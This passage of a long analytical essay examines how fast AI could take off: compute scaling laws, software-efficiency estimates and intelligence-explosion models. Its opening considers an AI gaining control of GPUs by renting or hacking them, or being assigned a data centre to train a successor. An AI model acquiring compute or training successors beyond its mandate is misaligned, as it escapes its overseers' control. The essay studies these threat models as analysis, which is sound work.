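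He also thought it very unlikely that an AI could get the GPUs. It would need the money or the hacking skill to control a large fraction of them for at least a day. By his estimate, only about a tenth were available to rent, and renting all of them would cost over $1 million an hour. The AI would also need a design much better than its rivals' and a way to train one model across machines around the world. If distributed training worked badly, the useful compute would fall by a factor of 10 to 100, and each step would take that much longer.

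An AI couldn't easily break into a bigger machine, either. Training the first human-level system would probably have required one of the largest supercomputers, so a machine several orders of magnitude larger probably wouldn't exist.

### The same sums in 2026

Some of these premises are out of date. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), the research institute Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 MW. At Cannell's rate of 1 kW per GPU, that would power nearly a million 2023-era GPUs. One site can therefore roughly match what he thought all the world's GPUs could do, and probably exceed it, since newer chips tend to perform more operations per watt.

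This overturns his view that a data centre of that size was out of reach and that training runs of 10^27 FLOP were not feasible any time soon. A million of the GPUs he considered could finish such a run in less than two weeks at full speed, or in about a month at an average of 40% of full speed. Having the chips in one place also weakens his argument about distributed training. The AI might not have to steal or rent hardware either, because the company that owns the site could assign it to design and train a successor there.

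Cannell's estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level system has also held up poorly. By published estimates, the largest training runs have used more than 10^26 FLOP, the top of his range. If the range was right, those systems should be at human level or above. If they fall short, human-level AI must require more compute than he expected, or something other than compute.

Cannell could respond that he considered memory traffic as well as operations. He estimated that a brain moves between 10^23 and 10^25 bytes in and out of memory in about thirty years. GPT-4's training moved perhaps 10^22. A training run could match the brain in FLOP and still move far less data.

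The table's 10^24 FLOP column was already doubtful in 2023. Cannell estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times that much compute, and he considered it only a "proto-AGI", short of full human-level AI. A human-level system could therefore require only 10^24 FLOP if its software were much better than GPT-4's. This means the calculation's fastest case depends on a software breakthrough, even though the calculation was supposed to leave software out.

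Cannell's argument about lead times still holds. More than three years passed between his posts and Epoch's ranking, and it took companies with a great deal of money to build such sites. An AI that wanted a machine ten times larger than Colossus 2 would have to wait for somebody to build it. His premise that no vastly larger machine is available to hijack also holds, at least for an AI trained on one of the biggest sites. Hardware has grown much more than he expected, but that growth took years, and he was arguing against a leap that takes days or weeks.

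### What does a larger system gain?

It is unclear how much more capable an AI becomes with ten times as much compute. Cannell wrote in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a system's intelligence is proportional to the compute spent on training it. His follow-up assigns a tenfold increase in compute to each new level. Both statements can be true only if each level represents ten times as much intelligence as the one before, which nobody can check because there is no unit for measuring intelligence.

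Researchers can measure the loss, however. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the loss is its average error, measured by how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls with compute C much as it falls with network size, by a power law, except that the formula can include a floor, E:

L(C) = E + A × C^-a

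E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's writing is never completely predictable. The rest, A × C^-a, is the reducible loss. To halve it, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/a), which is a large factor because the exponent a is small.

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* fitted a curve with no floor (E = 0) and an exponent of about 0.05. Halving the loss then takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. A 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, included a floor. In its fit, the reducible loss has one part that falls with the number of parameters (exponent 0.34) and one that falls with the amount of data (exponent 0.28). If a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, both parts fall with an exponent of

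0.34 × 0.28 ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.15

Halving the reducible loss then takes roughly ninety (2^6.5) times as much compute. That is far less than a million times, but the improvement is still small for the compute used, since a tenfold increase removes only 30% of the reducible loss. The multiple is also sensitive to the fit. An exponent of 0.18 would lower it from ninety to about fifty.

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses these poor returns in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy means one divided by the loss, the 2020 curve implies that compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th power and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew that fast. Ord also points to OpenAI's chart for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its scores on a hard school mathematics test rise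 in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score requires several times more compute than the last.

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results look even worse because their curve flattens as compute grows, whereas a pure power law would give a straight line on his axes. But a floor on the loss would flatten the curve even if the reducible loss, the part above the floor, kept falling at the same rate. For example, if a model's total loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.69, scaling can halve the reducible loss of 0.31 but can never halve the total.

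We can use the same paper to estimate how much compute it would take to train a factory-sized brain. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Cannell's first post, assumed that a human-level model takes 10^28 FLOP to train, which he considered optimistic. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10,000 times as many parameters also needs 10,000 times as much data, so training it takes 10^8 times as much compute, or 10^36 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP a day, that would take about 27 million years. If the curve held that far, the larger model's reducible loss would be about a seventeenth of the smaller one's.

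Barnett expected that earlier AIs, somewhat smarter than people, would make human labour obsolete long before anyone trained such a system. His calculation is a strong objection to one giant network trained in today's way. It doesn't rule out a factory running a great many copies of a smaller network, and Habryka's remark is more plausible if we take it to mean such a factory.

### Small changes in error, large changes in ability

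These systems have improved a great deal despite such poor returns. By Ord's figures, training GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 took about 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly seventy times more at each step. A seventyfold increase lowers the loss by only 19% on the 2020 curve, and removes nearly half of the reducible loss on the Chinchilla curve. Yet Ord agrees that people could easily notice the difference between one model and the next.

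A small fall in average error can matter a great deal because most tokens are easy to predict. Even a weak model can guess that "States" or "Kingdom" probably follows "the United". Tokens that require a correct inference, such as those in the last line of a proof, are a small fraction of the text, so a model can get much better at predicting them while its average error barely changes.

Long tasks magnify small differences too. Suppose a task has 500 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in about 0.7% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time completes it in about 8%. Halving the error rate per step makes success about twelve times as likely and doubles the length of task that the system completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138. This is only an illustration, because real systems can notice and correct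 some of their mistakes, and errors per step may not fall in line with loss. But it shows how a modest technical gain could turn an AI that can't run a research project into one that sometimes can.

Ord accepts the general point, writing that measures of quality scale very poorly with resources but that the effects in the world may scale much better. Companies kept spending because the costs, though growing quickly, were still affordable and the possible benefits were enormous. This spending has produced impressive yearly progress in AI, even though progress per dollar has been unimpressive.

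The benefit of a larger network also depends on the task. Cannell argues that Go is so simple that networks stop getting better at predicting it at a very small size, so most of a brain-sized network would be wasted on it. The real world is far more complicated, and he sees no limit to what a larger network can learn about it. A commenter on his follow-up objected that AI also beats people at Dota 2, a video game far more complicated than Go. If large brains are at their best in complex worlds, the machine's advantage should have been smaller in Dota 2. Cannell's claim may be right about some tasks, but testing it requires a measure of complexity.

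Better algorithms might improve the returns to scale. Ord maintains that ordinary algorithmic progress only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, without improving the exponents. The Transformer may be an exception, since Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grew with compute. Ord thinks larger changes are possible, because humans learn to think without reading an entire internet. He warns that somebody might discover a method that scales much better and then run it on all the data centres that companies built for the old one. That hardware would make the discovery far more dangerous than it would have been on a few machines.

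### Is the human brain an enlarged primate brain?

The evolution of the human brain resembles a scaling experiment. Cannell views the human brain as an ordinary primate brain that received about ten times as much training compute. He attributes a factor of three to its larger size, another factor of three to a longer childhood, and the small remainder to adjustments to the design.

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* supports part of this. It describes scale as probably the main architectural difference between human and other primate brains, ahead of the relative sizes of brain regions or how the brain matures. But ranking scale above maturation conflicts with Cannell's version, in which a longer childhood contributes as much as a bigger brain.

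According to Cannell, Yudkowsky believes that evolution found some core of general intelligence that earlier primates lacked. In this view, humans have only a minimal early version of it, so a better version could be much more capable on similar hardware. The history of our species is mostly evidence about software if Yudkowsky is right, and mostly about scale if Cannell is.

A human brain ten times larger would be a remarkable mind, though probably not as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. One LessWrong commenter guessed that such a brain, once it had adapted, would gain about four standard deviations of IQ. Only about one person in 30,000 is that far above the average. Cannell's account may seem to imply a more frightening jump. On the Chinchilla curve, a tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and if roughly that much separates apes from humans, the next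 tenfold increase might do something comparable.

Cannell avoids the frightening conclusion by giving culture most of the credit for human intelligence. Without culture, he says, humans are not much smarter than apes. He thinks the extra compute was just enough for language, which let people pass on what they had learned, whereas nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. The step to language happens only once, so he doesn't expect AI to repeat it.

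One reader replied that if efficient brains prevent AI from leaping ahead of humans, they should also have prevented humans from leaping ahead of other animals. Cannell can distinguish the two cases only by claiming that the step that set humans apart can't be repeated, and he does little to show that no other step of similar importance exists. Culture can't fully explain the human step either, because chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to talk or do algebra.

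AI might also gain from a better form of culture. Cannell himself notes that AI systems can run much faster than people, don't have to die, and can keep absorbing knowledge indefinitely. A commenter on the follow-up added that people can't keep up with all the research papers and software in their own field, and expected AI researchers to collaborate far better than humans can. These advantages don't require a new core of intelligence, but they suggest that a group of AIs could gain much more from adding members than a group of humans does, which would make the factory more dangerous than its scaling curve implies.

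### If neither hardware nor software could improve

In another exchange from the same period, Cannell proposed a stricter test. He imagined a world where Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper circuits, has ended, nothing can get more out of each operation than the brain does, training human-level AI takes at least 10^24 FLOP, and there is no significant room to improve hardware or software. He asked whether Yudkowsky's model of a sudden leap would be correct "in the slightest" in that world.

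One critic agreed that these assumptions were approximately correct but still expected superintelligence within weeks of human-level AI. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI significantly more competent than the best human at every relevant intellectual task. He thought Cannell was measuring the wrong kind of efficiency, and that what matters is how well a system performs at research, or at taking over the world, given the money and compute it starts with.

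The critic's estimate that takeoff could take weeks depends on improvement that the thought experiment was supposed to exclude. He accepted that there might be no room to improve on the measures Cannell had studied, such as energy per operation or the amount of data needed to learn a task. But he did not accept that developers had run out of ways to get more capability from each dollar or FLOP, and he expected the leap to come mostly from software.

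A scenario that excludes efficiency gains would have to rely on more chips. Suppose a developer trains the first human-level system with 10^26 FLOP over 100 days, which takes about 12,000 of the GPUs Cannell assumed. When the run ends, the same GPUs can run between 1,000 and 12,000 copies, depending on which of his estimates for a brain-sized network we use. The developer goes overnight from having no human-level AI to having a thousand or more workers. Cannell suspected that developers would also soon be able, at great expense, to run one such mind at 100 or 1,000 times human speed. But he pointed out that this gives no more total brainpower than running many copies side by side.

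Many human-level copies together meet the critic's definition of superintelligence only if numbers and speed can substitute for ability. With the same software, the developer has to train a larger model to get a better mind. Cannell expected competitive training runs to last a few months or more. He also thought much of the further progress would come from specialised skills, each of which might need its own very large model, and that this would slow takeoff.

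The developer could go faster if it had spare chips. A run ten times larger would take 1,000 days on the original 12,000 GPUs, but about 20 days on 600,000. So if the first human-level run had used no more than 2% of the chips available to the developer, the next level could arrive within three weeks, even with no improvement in hardware or software. But Cannell expected that first run to need one of the largest machines in the world, so the developer would have far fewer than fifty times as many chips available.

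## How fast is software raising what the same hardware can do?

Cannell's critic expected the leap to superintelligence to come mostly from software, so his case depends partly on how fast software is improving. Researchers usually measure this by picking a level of performance and tracking how much the compute needed to reach it falls each year. If a test score took 10^24 FLOP of training to reach last year and takes 10^23 FLOP this year, software efficiency has risen tenfold.

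The reverse measure is how much performance rises when compute is fixed. This is closer to the idea of intelligence on fixed hardware, but it needs a scale that stays useful for years, and models soon get nearly everything right on most tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

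A simple formula then connects the two measures:

C = k × ln F + b

With training compute held constant, better software would still have raised the capability of the leading models by 0.297 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. To get the same gain from hardware alone, developers would have had to multiply training compute by e^(0.297/k) each year, where k is how much capability grows with compute. With the average k of 0.168, that is a factor of about 6.

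The best models actually improved by 0.55 points a year, so by this estimate software provided slightly more than half of the progress and extra compute the rest. Ho and colleagues also found a rough conversion from their scale to METR's time horizons, in which a gain of 0.3 points makes the tasks a model can complete about three times as long.

### New chess engines on old computers

Chess allows both comparisons in a single unit, the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. A chess engine chooses its move by searching through possible continuations, so it plays better on a faster computer. In one series of matches between copies of the same engine, doubling the search from 128,000 positions to 256,000 added 136 points, while doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79.

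Running a new chess engine on old hardware shows how much software adds. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* does this with Stockfish 8, which had a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions. With only as much compute as a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer chip from 1997, it still reached about 3,000. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The author estimates that Stockfish 8 would fall to Kasparov's level only on a 100 MHz 486, a chip available in 1994. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an earlier analysis of the same engine by the same author, puts the software gain at about two orders of magnitude of compute, or ten years of hardware progress.

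A participant in the discussion of these tests estimated that Stockfish gained about 700 points in eight years at constant compute, which was fast by historical standards. At 100 points per doubling of hardware, that gain equals seven doublings, or 128 times as much hardware. With the measured values of 136 and 79 points per doubling, the multiple is about 35 or 465. The software gains were therefore equivalent to hardware growing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 each year. This calculation is rough because some engines gain more from a doubling than others. The same participant attributed about 70% of the improvement in computer chess over 25 years to hardware and about 30% to software.

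Even in chess, the gain from software depends on the machine. *Measuring hardware overhang* notes that engines built on neural networks perform worse on slow hardware than classical engines do. An advance that improves play on a modern computer could help much less on a 486.

Cannell's example of the Atari 2600, on which no programmer could run a modern game engine, is compatible with the chess results. The Atari had only 128 bytes of working memory, so no saving in arithmetic would help. A chess program can work in very little memory because it can discard each position after evaluating it. Language models are more like the game engine, since the computer has to store all of their parameters. Cannell's example also concerns one particular program, whereas the reverse measure would be how good a game anyone could write for the Atari.

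A better objection to the chess results is that although Stockfish 8 can run on a 1994 computer, people in 1994 might not have been able to write it. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever algorithms would never have appeared if the price of compute had stayed constant, because researchers find them by trial and error and every trial uses compute. Running new software on old hardware shows what that hardware could do, but not how quickly people restricted to it would have found the software.

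### Estimates for language models

The most widely cited estimate is that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed hundreds of models. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, when developers later teach it to follow instructions or to reason at length, so it mainly describes an earlier period.

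The more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues is sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The range is wide because k, which reflects how much compute raises capability, is hard to measure. A smaller k means that more of the observed progress is attributed to software. To measure k, they needed families of models that differed in compute but used the same training recipe, and they had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. The first two imply a software gain of about 4-fold or 5-fold a year, and the third implies 20-fold.

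The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Its author, Aaron Scher, took a series of scores on a widely used index of AI capability. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

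Epoch AI's literature review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10-fold software progress a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and led the 2024 and 2025 studies, describes the evidence as shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day.

All of these estimates use existing models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, instead trained their own small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each. They took one published recipe for building a model and one published collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 raised efficiency only 1.57-fold a year.

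| Estimate | Evidence | Gain in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training of existing models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores and three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2–50× |
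| Patel and Han | New training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The MIRI figure measures catch-up progress, which is how fast developers reduce the compute needed to match what another model has already done. Followers have an advantage because they can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such compute counts usually leave out the teacher's own training. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so the catch-up rate is a much better guide to how soon others will have enough compute to reproduce a known capability than to how far anyone can push beyond it on the same hardware.

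Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. Early ones gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as a tenfold increase in training compute would have given, but they use far more compute for each answer. Some of the compute they appear to save in training is therefore used at inference instead.

Estimates of software progress also depend on the chosen performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a 2020 study that found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. New methods would look less valuable with an easier target, because old methods could have reached it with a little more compute. If the target were hard enough, an old method might need an enormous amount of compute, and nearly all the progress would be attributed to software.

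Some of the disagreement is noise. Scher's trend lines range from about 2-fold a year to nearly 30,000-fold, and the steepest covers less than seven months of model releases. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* said this spread showed the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, were behind the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew his point about the two models. He still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But he forecast that the training compute needed to reach one benchmark target would fall roughly 13-fold within a year, so he and Scher both thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

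The threefold figure may be too high, because the 2024 study assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the economist Parker Whitfill calculated that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Other estimates also come to about threefold, but they do little to confirm the figure because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 study's figure with two of these, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate that starts from the falling prices of AI models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

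"Software" in these estimates also includes better training data. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data raised efficiency 12-fold over six years, and better models and training methods raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gives 44-fold, but the combined improvement was only about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year), so the two gains partly overlapped. Careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. The gains from selection are also limited, since most of the collections Patel and Han tested came from the same stock of web pages.

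### Do the gains hold at every scale?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides innovations into two kinds. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at any scale, while compute-dependent ones help a lot when the developer has plenty of compute but do little for a small model, or even make it worse. The paper measures gains as Gundlach and colleagues do, by the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed for the same result.

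They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20-fold to 50-fold, using translation results from the paper that introduced it. In English-to-German translation, a basic Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP beat the best earlier system, a combination of several models that took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, about 23 times as much. They put multi-query attention, which lets parts of a Transformer share stored data, in the same category. Its training gain is about 1-fold, which means no improvement, but in the original tests it cut the time to produce each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, a saving that matters more as models grow.

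Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, adding different innovations to a baseline model:

| Innovation | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some earlier tokens) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
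| Rotary embeddings (encode each token's position) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of the previous two, plus FlashAttention (makes better use of a GPU's memory) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two, classed as compute-dependent, harmed the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. This fits the theory, but neither showed a gain at either size. The result for sparse attention is also puzzling, because the larger model finished with a lower error than the baseline, which should mean a gain above 1. The supposedly compute-independent innovations lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size. The experiment can't show whether that decline would continue, because it tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and the runs stopped well before training was complete.

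Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, whose comparison of LSTMs and Transformers appeared earlier, tested more sizes and provide better evidence. They also removed individual innovations from a small Transformer to see how much each contributed. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. A modern Transformer and one without several innovations made since 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate, so those innovations seem to help about equally at every scale tested.

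The gains that grow with scale came from two changes. The move from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain by 2023, they estimate, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and data gave another 3.7-fold. By their extrapolation, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

This makes a yearly rate of software progress hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold, which implies no yearly progress. The advantage over LSTMs can grow without any new inventions, as long as developers keep buying more compute.

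The evidence for this view is incomplete. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for software that changes how fast performance improves with scale and found a negligible effect, although observations of existing models may be too noisy to detect it. Epoch AI points out that the MIT results depend on extending trends from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude. It adds that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. So scale probably accounts for a large part of the measured progress but can't account for all of it.

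### What a fixed stock of hardware would gain

In effective compute, a tenfold gain in software equals a tenfold gain in hardware. But if the gain from software grows with scale, a developer who never buys more chips gets less from software than the published rate suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, and that an early version of the Transformer had a 352-fold advantage at 2023 levels. A laboratory that had kept its 2017 hardware would have received only about the 77-fold gain.

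Small machines would have gained even less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 20-fold improvement since 2012 for a run of 10^16 FLOP, or only about 1.3-fold a year. They note that this is smaller than the 32-fold gain in hardware that Moore's law would give in ten years. Their estimate and Patel and Han's 1.57-fold result come from runs far too small for us to infer the rate for a modern data centre that stopped growing.

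Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the standard formula, in which capability equals software quality A multiplied by training compute T, is wrong. They also consider an extreme alternative in which better software helps only while there is enough compute to use it. One formula that behaves this way is capability = T × min(A, T). With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 would increase capability tenfold, but raising it to 1,000 would add nothing until the developer had more compute. Real software is unlikely to hit such a sharp limit, but the example shows how better algorithms could be of little use on a developer's existing hardware. Such a limit would also affect whether software improvements can speed up further software improvements.

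DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, is a well-known case of progress under hardware limits. US export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to advanced chips, but the model's final training run took only 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s, and Sanderson and colleagues report that it performed no better. The elevenfold difference is impressive, though some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and Meta's model may have been unusually inefficient. DeepSeek also had a great deal of hardware. Its final run was equivalent to running about 1,900 GPUs for two months, and several of its methods work best at large scale. The company's chief executive said that its problem had never been money, but the bans on advanced chips.

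Limited hardware could also stop researchers from discovering better methods. They may abandon an innovation that would work at scale because it looks useless in a small experiment, and ideas that look good in small models often disappoint in large ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, expects this to slow software progress when compute is scarce. He suggests that compute-dependent innovations may account for about 99% of the historical gain.

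He also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions. Davidson thinks researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and notes that progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many innovations that work at scale. If he is right, a shortage of compute would hinder discovery much more for an independent researcher than for a large company whose stock of chips had stopped growing.

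## Could better software alone produce a fast takeoff?

A company whose stock of chips had stopped growing could still expand its research staff by having AI do the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ thousands. The estimate is based on the hardware generating about 10^13 tokens a day and an AI model using roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of a researcher's work. It assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would stop serving its customers so it could use all of its hardware for research.

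In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. If AI systems that do AI research doubled the efficiency of their own software, the same chips could run twice as many of them. But discoveries usually get harder to make as the easier ones are used up. Progress speeds up only if the number of these systems grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the research.

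### The standard model

Toby Ord sets out the usual mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research by people:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because many of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the yearly percentage gain from a fixed staff halves each time A doubles.

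When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency, L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C is constant, only the last term changes. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so A grows faster than exponentially. When λ equals β, growth is exponential. When λ is less than β, each doubling of A takes longer than the one before.

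Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. They assume the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

For a case on the other side of the line, we can use computer chess. Tadepalli cites an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio of λ to β there. If β is 1 and λ is 0.83, each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last. With the same 4.5 months for the first doubling, the two cases soon diverge:

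| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.83, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 2 weeks | 11.5 months |
| All nine (a 512-fold gain) | 17 months | 68 months |
| Pace at the end, compared with the start | more than 10 times as fast | about a third as fast |

The right-hand column shows a slow takeoff, though a 512-fold gain in under six years would still be remarkable. The left-hand column is harder to classify because all nine doublings together take nearly a year and a half, but the last three take only about two months. At the final pace, progress that takes a year at today's rate would take about five weeks.

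The estimates behind the left-hand column are weak. The 90% intervals for the ratio of λ to β in the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a slowdown. The λ value of 1.40 is also odd. Ord and Tadepalli both restrict λ to 1 or less, because doubling the number of people working at the same time shouldn't more than double the pace, but at 1.40 it makes research 2.6 times as fast. If we keep the same ratio but lower λ to 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

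Chan and colleagues point out a more serious problem. The estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on bigger machines, as much of the gain from the Transformer did. The ratio would then be lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true ratio could be higher.

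### Each round takes time

Because A measures only how much labour a chip can supply, Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He warns that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on problems whose answers it can't. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could improve rapidly at AI research without improving much at other work.

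Ord's other main objection is that the equations let every improvement feed back instantly. In reality, someone has to design, train and test the improved system before it can contribute. He calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time".

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of why the length of each round of improvement matters. Suppose AI systems doing research can keep doubling computer speeds, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This explosion depends on the rounds getting shorter. Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, capability can't become infinite in finite time, however much each round adds.

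A minimum length for each round of improvement doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per three months. If the improvement feeds back continuously, A becomes infinite after three months. If it feeds back only at the end of each three-month round, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 after a year. This growth is finite, but it might still be too fast for people trying to control the system.

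Training runs are the most obvious source of delay, and they can last three months or more. In the accelerating case above, the third doubling already takes less than three months. If each doubling required its own three-month run, progress could never exceed 1.5 times its starting pace (4.5 months ÷ 3 months). Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving a finished model or by making training faster, and one new model might bring several doublings at once. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how much these methods can help.

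Some loops are much shorter, such as when an AI rewrites the code around a finished model, which can take seconds. But Ord expects the AI to run out of useful changes quickly if the model stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI replaced people in the research process, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. Even the steady stage could be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

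### Doing more tasks, and doing them cheaply

The standard model assumes that AI can already do all the research. Tadepalli's model drops this assumption. It separately tracks AI's capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency, which is its output per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks complement one another, so even a lot of extra coding can't fully make up for a shortage of good ideas about what to code.

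If AI could do half of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how easily one task can replace another. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. How close output gets to the limit depends on how much AI labour the company's chips can supply. If AI could do nearly every task but the chips supplied only as much labour as the company's human staff, output could at most double.

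An explosion thus requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. Tadepalli measures each by its returns, which are the number of times that efficiency, or the capability ceiling, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When returns are above 1, each round of progress adds more than enough research effort to produce the next.

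He estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. These are continuous growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07.

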